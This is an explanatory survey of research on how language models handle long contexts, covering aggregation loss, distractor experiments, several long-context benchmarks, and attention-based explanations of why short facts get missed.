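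On the failed quiz, GPT-5 mini got 0% on extraction, 0% on inference and 100% on faithfulness, the scores it would get by answering "not mentioned" thirty times. It got the same scores in all three of its failures under the stricter prompt. The model probably declined the whole quiz at once rather than failing to find ten facts one by one. A second run might have gone differently, even with the settings that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili chose to make the output as repeatable as possible.

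They anticipate the objection about position and reply that Haiku scored only 20% on inference even when the facts were at the edges, where a position effect should have helped. This partly answers the objection, but Haiku scored only 48% on inference at full length when all the facts were in one paragraph, so more than half of the failure was present without any scattering. The reply also doesn't answer the objection for GPT-5 mini, which scored 100% on both extraction and inference with the facts at the edges.

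A fairer test of dispersal compares the average score across all depths when the facts are in one paragraph with the score when they are spread evenly, since both cover the whole text. On that comparison, only Haiku did clearly worse with dispersed facts. Its extraction score fell from 68% to 30% and its inference score from 48% to zero. DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini were no worse at extraction, and Gemini's drop from 99% to 90% amounts to one extraction question out of ten. Dispersal may well lower some models' scores, but one quiz per model isn't enough to show by how much.

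The extraction questions are also limited because each needs only one fact. They test whether a model can find ten short facts in ten places, but not whether it can combine them. The inference questions test this better, since they often need more than one fact. Averaged over the nine distributions, Gemini and GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher on inference than on extraction, but DeepSeek scored 79% on inference and 98% on extraction, and Haiku scored 18% and 34%. DeepSeek's gap was only seven points when the facts were in one paragraph, so scattering them may have made it harder for that model to combine facts it could still find.

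### One document or many

Answering a business question often requires facts from several files. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, measured how much accuracy models lose on such questions, using a method called RIKER. RIKER starts with a database of invented facts, whereas most test designers start with documents and pay people to write questions and answers. Templates turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations that agree with one another. A program can then compute the right answer to any question, so marking doesn't require another model. Roig also generated three new sets of documents from the same settings and retested four models. The scores of the best two varied by only about 1.5 points across the original and new sets.

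Single-document questions ask for a fact such as the monthly rent in one lease. Cross-document questions ask how many leases a landlord has, which of two landlords has more, or what all the rents add up to. At 32,000 tokens, the better models did at least as well on cross-document questions as on single-document ones. Qwen3-235B, for example, correctly answered 95.5% of the cross-document questions and 85.2% of the single-document ones. Its cross-document score fell to 75.5% at 128,000 tokens and 55.5% at 200,000, while its single-document scores at those lengths were 92.3% and 83.5%. Weaker models fell further. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B scored 26.6% on cross-document questions and 69.9% on single-document ones.

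*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a much larger study, reports the same pattern from 172 billion tokens of testing on 35 open-weight models. The best model, GLM 4.5, showed almost no gap at 32,000 tokens, scoring 97.7% on single documents and 96.3% across documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B lost about 11 points on single documents and 32 points across documents. Both studies have the same sole author, company and method, and many of the same models, so the second does not independently confirm the first. It does add precision, because Roig ran every model eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token.

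In both studies, longer contexts also contained more documents. The 2025 sets contained 10 leases at 32,000 tokens, 37 at 128,000 and 60 at 200,000. A question about the total rent of all leases therefore required six times as many figures at the longest length as at the shortest, while a question about one lease still required only one. The widening gap shows that models do worse when they have more to read and more to combine, but it doesn't show which matters more.

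In some of the cross-document failures, the model's output never ended, as also happened in *OOLONG*. In Roig's first study, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached its output limit on 37% of cross-document questions at 200,000 tokens, compared with 0.3% at 32,000. Single-document questions rarely caused this in any model. The second study found that endless outputs were more common at a temperature of zero, which many people choose for factual work because it removes the randomness. In the worst case, they were 48 times as common as at a temperature of one.

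Roig also asked about people and companies that appeared in none of the documents. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 53% of these trick questions. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take that much text invented answers to at least 10% of them. An agent answering the contract question might therefore make the opposite mistake to missing an email and report an exception that no one granted.

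### Real documents

RIKER's documents come from templates and are tidier than real ones. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 questions in English and Chinese about real documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Leading models averaged over 80 out of 100 on finding and ranking passages and on putting events in order, but 57.72 on "aggregation and clustering", which includes sorting documents into groups and ranking words by frequency.

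Chen and colleagues describe this as a significant gap between retrieval and aggregation. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a ranking earns partial credit for being roughly in order, while some of the aggregation answers are marked either right or wrong. Aggregation also did not have the lowest score. Question answering and summarising both averaged below 55, and spotting contradictions and keeping track of a long dialogue averaged below 49. The low score for contradictions may matter more to the manager than the aggregation score, because the email and the ninety-day clause contradict each other.

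The test allows a better comparison because nearly every type of task has one version that depends on part of the document and another that depends on all of it, usually with the same marking scheme. Models scored between 7.3 and 10.8 points lower on the versions that needed the whole text, a modest loss compared with those in *OOLONG* and RIKER. Length made very little difference to the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000.

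Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, used texts of up to ten million tokens. They collected company accounts, university statistics and property documents, and wrote questions such as which companies' basic earnings per share were higher than their diluted earnings per share. To get reliable answers, they had three models extract the key figures from each document several times, kept only the values that most extractions agreed on, and ran a database query on the resulting table. The tested models received the original documents.

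Given about 128,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 answered 82% of questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80%. With about a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 51%, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 37%, and MiniMax-M1 fell from 71% to 12%.

GPT-5 scored 82% in *CorpusQA* but 46% in *OOLONG* at the same nominal length. The number of things to combine probably explains most of the difference. Lu and colleagues discarded documents of fewer than 10,240 tokens, and their shortest sets averaged 92,500 tokens, so a typical set held nine documents at most. An *OOLONG* context of similar length can hold about 2,000 text messages. At a million tokens, a *CorpusQA* set could hold nearly ninety documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about half of the questions wrong at that length. Even a model that overlooks only a small share of items will usually miss at least one in a long list.

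Searching for the most relevant passages works badly for such questions, because every document is relevant. When Lu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a standard retrieval system in place of the full text, it scored 56% at 128,000 tokens, 17% at a million and 1% at ten million. At the two largest sizes, the retrieval system sometimes returned fewer passages than there were documents, which made a correct answer impossible. Bertsch and colleagues also found that GPT-5 scored 16 points lower on a single *Critical Role* episode when it had to search the transcript, in up to five steps, than when it read all of it.

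Lu and colleagues also tried a "memory agent", which reads the documents in chunks, keeps notes of a fixed size and answers from them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 68% at 128,000 tokens and 45% at a million, which was better than retrieval but worse than reading everything at once. It was the only method that still worked at four and ten million tokens, but it scored only 22% and 11%.

A person would not necessarily score higher. A human expert who attempted twelve questions at each size, with a limit of 90 minutes per question, got 75% right at 128,000 tokens and 50% at a million, and finished no questions at the larger sizes. These figures are rough because they come from one person and few questions, but they suggest that models fail here on work that people also find very hard to do by hand and would normally do with a spreadsheet.

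### The strongest models of late 2026

Most of the models above are at least about a year old, and newer ones do far better on the long-context tests that their developers report. The programmer Simon Willison notes on his blog that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with 512,000 to a million.

That test is the hardest version of MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). The model reads a long invented conversation in which the user makes the same request up to eight times, perhaps for a poem on a particular topic, among many similar requests. It then has to reproduce one of the replies, such as the second poem. This is much harder than the original needle test, because the needles resemble the surrounding text and only their order distinguishes one needle from another. But the model copies its answer from a single passage and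 doesn't have to combine that passage with anything else.

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5 include GraphWalks, a test that requires combining facts from across a long text. The model receives a long list of one-way links between nodes, with random codes as names. In the "parents" version, it must list every node that links directly to a given one. In the "BFS" (breadth-first search) version, it must follow links from a given node for a set number of steps, then list the nodes it reaches. The score, F1, falls when the list leaves out a correct node or includes a wrong one.

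According to Agentpedia's summary of the system card (the developer's published report on the model's tests), Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents version with a million tokens. On BFS it scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, up from 85.9 and 68.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Finding every relevant line in a million tokens is therefore nearly solved when the lines have a fixed format and the name matches exactly. Following a chain is harder, partly because a model that misses an early link can also miss everything after it.

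High scores on such tests don't guarantee good results on prose. In the clearest example, Bertsch and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but scored far below GPT-5 on the short items in *OOLONG*, mostly because it declined to try. The newest closed models in their main results are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Astra and Mythos 5 would very likely score higher, though researchers in 2026 still counted *OOLONG* among the tests that frontier models had not mastered.

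When the contract question depends on a late October delivery, the model has to follow a chain much like those in GraphWalks, from the email to the delivery schedule to the warehouse note. The chain has only three parts, in about 20,000 tokens, so its length should be easy for a model that can follow links through a million tokens. The links themselves may be harder to follow than those in GraphWalks, where names match exactly and every link is valid and counts equally. The warehouse note might identify the delivery by an order number that the email never mentions, and the schedule might exist in two versions, one of them out of date. The model would also have to decide whether an account manager's email can override a signed contract.

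## How can failed aggregation be told apart from a hard question?

When a model answers wrongly after reading 20,000 tokens, it may have lost the evidence among the other text, or the question may have been too hard for it anyway. A simple check is to ask the question again with only the passages needed to answer it. If the model still answers wrongly, the question is hard for that model, or the evidence or the answer key is faulty. If the model now answers correctly, the other text probably caused the failure. Outputs vary between runs, so researchers compare scores over many questions instead of relying on one retry.

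### Subtracting the scores

Aggregation loss is the score with the gold text alone minus the score with the other text present. On the biomedical questions used by Bianchi and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 96 with either the small or the large gold text alone, so the small text was not harder to understand. With the other text present, the model scored 48 with the small gold text and 73 with the large one, losses of 48 and 23 points.

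Some question sets are hard even without distractors. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) used questions from MuSiQue, where each answer depends on two to four Wikipedia paragraphs. Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 score of only 0.44 when it saw just those paragraphs. Aggregation loss can't account for that shortfall, which is more than half of the possible score.

Bianchi and colleagues used a gold-only run to rule out difficulty, a closed-book run to rule out memory, and a distractor-only run to rule out leaked answers. Memory and leaks both let a model score well without using the evidence, which makes the aggregation loss look smaller than it is. For the biomedical questions, they also tested the documents from each of the four search agents separately.

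The subtraction can't show why the other text hurt performance. Adding 20,000 tokens of distractors lengthens the context and also adds material that could mislead the model. To separate these effects, researchers have to change either the length or the amount of misleading material while holding the other fixed.

### Adding length without new content

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg made an early attempt in *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024). They wrote true-or-false questions that each required two facts, for example that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. They then padded the text from about 250 tokens to 3,000 without changing the facts or the question. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over chance.

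In one version, the padding consisted entirely of copies of the two key paragraphs, so there was no irrelevant text for the model to search through or be misled by. Accuracy still fell as the text grew. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than with irrelevant padding, so both length and content seemed to matter for those two models.

Some errors had little to do with finding the facts. When given longer texts, models more often replied that they had too little information, answered "false", or gave their answer before their reasoning, although the prompt had asked for the reasoning first.

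Later models do much better on this test. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives scores at 3,000 tokens of 97.7% and 97.9% for two small reasoning models that Microsoft built from Phi-4, an ordinary model that scored 82.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96.8% and GPT-4o 90.8%. A model that scores 97.7% with the padding can have an aggregation loss of at most 2.3 points. But these results show only that reasoning models have largely solved the problem at 3,000 tokens, which is very short by current standards.

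In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split familiar short problems into evidence and a question and put filler between the two, in tests of up to 30,000 tokens. To check whether the model could still find the text, they asked it in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

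They first used Paul Graham's essays as filler, then blank space. In a third version they masked the filler so that the model couldn't draw on it at all. The model then had exactly the same words to work with as in the short problem, but the evidence was further from the question. Finally, they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question.

The table shows how much 30,000 tokens of each kind changed Llama 3.1 8B's scores, in percentage points. The first task gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them.

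| Filler | Sum of three variables | School maths | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (accuracy) | 96% | 88% | 63% |
| Essays between evidence and question | −85 | −12 | −24 |
| Blank space between evidence and question | −48 | −7 | −20 |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | −50 | −20 | −21 |
| Blank space before the evidence | −20 | −7 | −19 |

On the multiple-choice questions, blank space did nearly as much harm as essays, so most of the loss seems to come from length. On the sums, essays lowered the score by 37 points more than blank space did, and moving the evidence next to the question recovered 28 of the 48 points lost to blank space. How much length, content and distance each matter therefore depends on the task. The figures are rough because Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and some results are odd. For example, masked filler did more harm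 than visible blanks on school maths.

The "perfect retrieval" in the title describes some of these results better than others. Llama recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems exactly, both in their short form and with 30,000 tokens of essays added. On the sums, its recitation score fell by 17 points at that length, so it may have been unable to retrieve some of the evidence.

The argument also has a gap, because the model recited the evidence in one run and solved the problem in another. The experiment shows that the model could retrieve the evidence when told to copy it, but not that it did so while answering. The multiple-choice prompt also ended with "The correct option is", which left the model no room to work through the problem first.

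Du and colleagues also tested three larger closed models with blank filler, and most lost much less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on school maths, one on multiple choice and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained six points on school maths, which is a negative aggregation loss. The exception was a Claude Sonnet model, which fell from 82% to about 15% on multiple choice. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of its answers were probably missing or in the wrong format.

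Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then answer from the recitation in a new, short context. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the context, this raised Mistral 7B's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored on the short problems alone. GPT-4o gained less on the document questions in *RULER*. Its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% on the harder of two sets at 32,000 tokens, and did not improve on the easier set at 128,000 tokens.

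The method depends on a complete recitation, since the model can't use anything it failed to copy. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the *RULER* test because their retrieval failures lowered the score directly. This dependence on copying also makes recitation a useful diagnostic. If the recited text contains the evidence and the model then answers correctly, the original failure was in using the evidence, not finding it. In the contract example, the result would depend on whether the agent copied the account manager's 14 words.

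### Changing the content but not the length

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (a different Levy) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the evidence about the same. They started with the 20 paragraphs that come with each MuSiQue question and removed distractors in stages until only the two to four supporting paragraphs were left. After each removal, they extended the remaining paragraphs with more text from the same Wikipedia articles.

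Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 did better with fewer documents, typically by 5 to 10%, while Qwen2 hardly changed. The researchers conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long text. But removing a distractor also made the supporting documents longer, so the improvement could partly be the size effect that Bianchi and colleagues found.

A further test makes that less likely to be the full explanation. When the researchers used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the larger models did better as the number of documents rose. If the researchers extended the documents as before, the supporting ones were getting shorter in this test too, yet scores rose. A simpler explanation is that text on the same subject confuses models, and the random paragraphs were replacing it.

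In most of these designs, a model may recognise the filler as irrelevant and ignore it. *Logic Haystacks* addresses this weakness. Sileo generated the filler with the same grammar as the evidence, so the same names and properties recur throughout. An automated theorem prover then checked that the text didn't contradict itself, and removed each piece of evidence in turn to confirm that the answer depended on it. This is a stricter form of the distractor-only control, because it proves that the filler provides no other way to derive the answer.

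Sileo then replaced the generated filler with the same number of sentences from Paul Graham's essays. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, found a single piece of evidence much more easily among the essays, even though the essays probably added more text. Their sentences are probably longer than the generated ones, which average about 12 tokens. When the contradiction depended on two pieces of evidence among 1,024 generated sentences, no model scored above 20%. All the models had near-perfect scores on the ordinary needle test at 32,000 tokens or more.

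Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg found the opposite: text from unrelated books usually did more harm than paragraphs of the same type as the evidence. The two results may be compatible, because how hard similar filler is to discard can depend on what it shares with the question. Levy et al.'s similar paragraphs never mentioned the people in the question, so a model could use names to rule them out, whereas Sileo's filler repeated the relevant names.

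Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured how similar each needle was in meaning to its question. In short texts, most models did well even with the least similar needles, so those needles were not too hard in themselves. As the text grew longer, accuracy fell faster for the less similar needles.

Chroma also ran a gold-only comparison on realistic material, using 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did much better with the relevant parts alone. Reasoning raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. The gap was widest for the Claude models, mostly because they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave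 both. An aggregation loss is therefore easier to interpret when researchers count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models work better with less text. But it published its code, and the academic studies above suggest the same conclusion.

### Missing one fact out of ten

Fragmented evidence gives a model several chances to miss something, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at combining facts. If it finds each fact independently with probability *p*, it finds all *k* facts with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With ten facts and *p* = 0.95, that is about 0.60, so the model would fail on about 40% of the questions even if it combined the facts perfectly whenever it had them all.

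| Chance of finding each fact | 1 fact | 3 facts | 5 facts | 10 facts | 20 facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

To calculate the baseline for fragmented evidence, a tester leaves the whole context in place, asks about each fact separately, and multiplies the scores. If the score on the combined question is about the same as this product, there is no sign of further difficulty.

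If the score is lower, the next step is to give the model only the fragments, side by side. This shows how hard the facts are to join once the model has them. Suppose a tester has many questions like the version of the contract question that depends on an email, a delivery schedule and a warehouse note. In an invented set of results, the model finds each fact 95% of the time, so the product is 86%, but it answers only 60% of the combined questions correctly. When given only the three fragments, it scores 90%. Missed facts and joining errors would together lower the score to about 77% (0.86 × 0.90). The other 17 points are lost only when the model has to find and join the facts in the same long text.

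A tester can also put the fragments next to each other inside the full context, which removes the distance between them without changing the length. When Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg did this with their two key paragraphs, most models were more accurate.

Their published averages also allow a rough version of the product test. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't solve a question, and half of those guesses were right, then 92% accuracy means they solved 84% of the questions, and 68% means they solved 36%. The share they solved fell to 43% of its original level. Each question needed two facts, so finding each fact about 65% of the time would produce the whole decline (0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.42). The drop therefore doesn't by itself show any special difficulty in combining facts, though it doesn't rule one out.

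The baseline's weakest assumption is that a model finds or misses each fact independently. A model may miss several facts for the same reason, as GPT-5 mini seems to have done when it declined whole quizzes about Balzac's novel. In such cases the model finds all the facts or none, and its score on combined questions will be higher than the product. Averaging across texts can hide the same problem, because some texts are easier to search than others, so it is better to calculate the product for each question and then average the results.

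A cruder limit doesn't require the misses to be independent. If the model misses each of ten facts 5% of the time, it misses at least one in at most 50% of cases, even if the misses never coincide. It therefore finds all ten at least half the time, so a score below 50% means something else has gone wrong. In the invented contract results, the model misses each of the three facts 5% of the time and fails at the joining step 10% of the time, so it should score at least 75%. The observed 60% is too low for these failures alone to explain, however they overlap.

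Both calculations assume that a fact is as easy to find in the combined question as when a tester asks about it directly, which is often untrue. "When was the October delivery due?" points to the delivery schedule, but the manager's question about ending the contract doesn't mention deliveries. The agent has to read the email before it has any reason to look at the schedule. Similarly, in *Logic Haystacks*, neither of two pieces of evidence contradicts the statement on its own. Some of the "further loss" may therefore come from difficulty recognising which facts matter rather than difficulty joining them.

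Prior knowledge, by contrast, makes the task easier. A model that can state one of the ten facts without the documents has only nine to find, so a closed-book run should test each fact as well as the final answer.

### Was there enough information to answer?

All of these tests need someone to identify the gold evidence in advance, which is rarely possible when an agent is doing real work. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs only the question and the text. The text is sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

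A model can make this judgement fairly well. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 93% of the time. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched them 81% of the time, and that method requires knowing the answer.

A wrong answer suggests a retrieval gap if the context was insufficient, and misuse of the context if it was sufficient, although the question may also be hard. Joren and colleagues found both kinds of error in every model they tested. When the context was sufficient, the models usually gave a wrong answer more often than they declined. Some of these errors came from failing to combine facts that were all present, and others from a source that disagreed with the answer key. The researchers could not explain a substantial number of them.

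Correct answers also need to be sorted by how the model reached them. The leading models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think the models mostly knew these answers from training, but sometimes filled a gap in a chain of facts or guessed right on a yes-or-no question. The manager's question is also yes-or-no, so an agent could get it right without ever opening the mailbox.

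The same method casts some doubt on the gold-only scores for MuSiQue. Joren and colleagues' rater classified the context as insufficient for 55.4% of a sample of its questions, although the collection is supposed to supply all the necessary paragraphs. The rater makes mistakes, perhaps more often on questions with several steps. But if it is even roughly right, Llama's F1 score of 0.44 is partly due to missing information, not just difficult reasoning.

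A sufficient context can also support the wrong answer. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately, because nobody knows the right answer while an agent is working. Suppose the agent finds the contract but not the email. The ninety-day clause gives a clear and plausible answer to the manager's question, so the rater would probably call the context sufficient. The agent's "no" would then look like a utilization gap or even a correct answer, although the agent actually failed because it never found the email.

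## Why does a short fact lose out inside the model?

Control runs can show that the surrounding text caused a wrong answer, but not how. The leading explanation for why models miss short evidence involves attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among tokens, so a short text tends to receive a small share. This explanation fits many of the results so far, though researchers have tested it mainly in small open models.

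### How a model divides its attention

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For each token the model processes, a head gives a score to that token and every earlier one. In a head that helps to answer questions, tokens relevant to the question get high scores. The softmax function turns these scores into shares by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the results are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the shares are 84%, 11% and 4%. The head then passes on a mixture of information from the three tokens in those proportions.

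The attention shares always add up to one, so a token can gain attention only if others lose some. No share is ever quite zero, so thousands of barely relevant tokens can together receive a lot of attention.

Suppose that every token in the gold text has the same score, that tokens in easy distractors score lower by a margin *D*<sub>e</sub>, and that tokens in hard distractors score lower by a smaller margin *D*<sub>h</sub>. An easy token then counts for *e*<sup>−*D*<sub>e</sub></sup> of a gold token, and a hard one for *e*<sup>−*D*<sub>h</sub></sup>. With *T*<sub>g</sub> gold tokens and *T*<sub>d</sub> distractor tokens, of which a proportion *p* are hard, the gold text's share of the attention is:

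*T*<sub>g</sub> / (*T*<sub>g</sub> + *T*<sub>d</sub> [(1 − *p*) *e*<sup>−*D*<sub>e</sub></sup> + *p* *e*<sup>−*D*<sub>h</sub></sup>])

The formula is adapted from a lemma by Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*. They give the gold passage a weight of 1 whatever its length, on the grounds that it is tiny compared with the distractors, so their lemma can't distinguish short gold texts from long ones. Keeping *T*<sub>g</sub> is an addition to their work. (The formula also leaves out their term for the question and instructions.)

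The table applies it to 20,000 distractor tokens, with a margin of 8.3 for easy tokens and 2.5 for hard ones. These margins are close to those Gao and colleagues measured in one model. An easy token then counts about 1/4,000 as much as a gold token, and a hard one about 1/12 as much.

| Proportion of distractors that are hard | Share of attention, 30 gold tokens | Share of attention, 600 gold tokens |
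| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 86% | 99% |
| 1% | 58% | 97% |
| 10% | 15% | 78% |
| 100% | 2% | 27% |

A fact's length hardly matters when all the distractors are easy, but matters a great deal when even a tenth of them are hard. This could be why models soon had no trouble finding Kamradt's sandwich sentence among essays on startups, yet still miss equally short facts among documents on the same subject. If a tenth of the contract file were hard distractors, the account manager's 19-token sentence would get about 10% of the attention.

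These figures are illustrative, not measured. The tokens in a real passage have different scores, and many of those in a long worked solution have little to do with the question, so the solution's real advantage is probably smaller. Heads also give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of the context, whatever they are. These tokens, called attention sinks, absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that after standard fine-tuning, only 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of the context.

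### The heads that find facts

Most attention heads play little part in finding facts. To identify the ones that matter, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran about 600 needle tests on each of several open models in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They counted how often a head attended most to the exact needle token that the model was copying into its answer. Only about 3 to 6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the needle's tokens, and the paper calls these retrieval heads.

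They then switched off about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of all heads, and every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. When only some of the retrieval heads were off, the model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. When all of them were off, it gave a made-up answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

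Different attention heads evidently pick up different parts of a sentence, so a model can miss part of a short fact. For example, it might retrieve "without any notice" but miss "for this year only".

Models also make mistakes when all their heads are working. When they invented an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the context, an attention sink. The heads were active when models copied the wrong passage, but they attended to the wrong place, which is consistent with competition from a hard distractor.

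Retrieval heads also matter when a model reasons step by step. Switching them off hurt Mistral 7B's performance on exam and maths questions only a little when it answered directly, but a lot when it reasoned step by step, because it had to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

### The first tenth of the hard distractors

Gao and colleagues kept the context length fixed and varied the proportion of hard distractors from none to all. They used four sets of questions, including HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search rated as relevant, excluding any that contained the answer. The rest of the context was either a few repeated sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") or random Wikipedia passages. Four open models answered 200 questions in each condition, with contexts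 of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B answered 87% of the Natural Questions correctly when all the distractors were repeated sentences, 72.5% when a tenth were hard and 62% when all were hard. Making the first tenth hard caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy, whereas a steady decline would have put 10% there. Gao and colleagues attribute the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B in their text, but their tables give 63% for that model. The largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, lost 14 points in total, half of them when the first tenth of the distractors were made hard.

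The formula produces the same pattern. Once hard distractors take most of the attention, adding more changes little, so the 30-token text in the table loses 71 points with the first tenth and only 13 with the rest. However, a tenth of 128,000 tokens is already about a hundred passages. The loss also didn't always come early. At 16,000 tokens, a little less than the contract file, only 2 of the 14.5 points Llama lost came with the first tenth.

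To check the explanation, Gao and colleagues measured the margins on the retrieval heads of two Llama models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the repeated sentences scored about 7 to 10 below the gold passage, while the hard distractors scored only 2 to 3 below it. On average, a token from a hard distractor counted about 340 times as much as one from the repeated sentences.

Exaggerating the differences between scores should help if hard distractors do harm by taking attention, but when Gao and colleagues tried it, Llama became less accurate at every proportion of hard distractors. They divided every score by 0.9 before the softmax, which would raise the share of the 30-token text in the example above from 15% to 19%. Accuracy may have fallen because Llama's training had fitted the rest of the model to the original scores. However, *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026)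 reports that sharpening attention more as the text gets longer improved retrieval in contexts longer than those used in training.

### Less competition or less text?

Gao and colleagues tested whether filtering helps by removing hard distractors or simply by shortening the context. They started with two contexts of about 131,000 tokens. In the first, 80% of the text was hard distractors, and they removed only those. In the second, 20% was hard distractors, and they removed only random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until 47,000 tokens were left. The first context pulled ahead only at 27,000 tokens, when it had almost no hard distractors left and the second consisted almost entirely of them.

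In another test, they shortened contexts with 20%, 50% or 80% hard distractors while keeping those proportions fixed, and the three sets of scores largely overlapped. They conclude that filtering usually helps because it shortens the context, and that removing hard distractors helps further only when almost none remain.

The formula doesn't easily explain this result. When only random passages were removed, the hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens, so the gold passage's share of attention should hardly have changed if random passages attract little attention. Random passages may attract more attention than repeated sentences do. With no hard distractors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68% on Natural Questions among repeated sentences but 44.5% among random passages, both at 128,000 tokens.

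The published scores allow a cleaner check of the formula. A 128,000-token context that is 20% hard contains as much hard text as a 32,000-token context that is 80% hard. If the rest of each context is repeated sentences, the formula gives the gold passage nearly the same share in both.

| Model and questions | 128,000 tokens, 20% hard | 32,000 tokens, 80% hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 70.5% | 71.5% |
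| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 47.5% | 58.0% |

In the first two rows, the amount of competing text accounts for nearly all of the harm. In the other two, the longer context did more harm than the formula predicts, and one of these rows involves questions that need more than one passage.

### Does attention cause the errors?

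The closest test so far is *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026). Five open models, none larger than 3 billion parameters, had to recall a code from a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." On each of 126,473 trials, Liu recorded how likely the model was to give the right code and how much attention the statement received. Depending on the model, attention explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much the surrounding text reduced that likelihood, while context length explained 2 to 8%.

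This is weaker support for the attention explanation than it looks, because most of the harm came from statements that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the prompt indicated which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens with no such contradiction, the models answered correctly 97 to 100% of the time, and attention explained only 2 to 10% of the small losses that remained. The account manager's email is easier to reconcile with the ninety-day clause, because it is explicitly an exception.

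Liu's results also weaken one argument that length alone lowers accuracy. Du and colleagues had masked the filler so that the model couldn't use it, and accuracy still fell. Liu found that masking neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did no harm when it was visible. Masking leaves long gaps between position numbers, and models aren't trained on such gaps, so they may be the cause of the drop.

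Correlations like Liu's can't show that low attention causes the errors. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) goes further. It reports that attention to the target and accuracy both fell as contexts grew, and that extra training at run time raised both. But such training may also change other things, so the higher attention may not be what improved accuracy.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised the share of attention going to articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small models by 16 to 24%. None of the models improved overall. This shows that a token can get more attention without becoming more useful, though it doesn't test attention to evidence. Similarly, *MMLongCite* (2025) found that a model that reads images and text needed high attention to the evidence to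 answer correctly, but that high attention wasn't enough.

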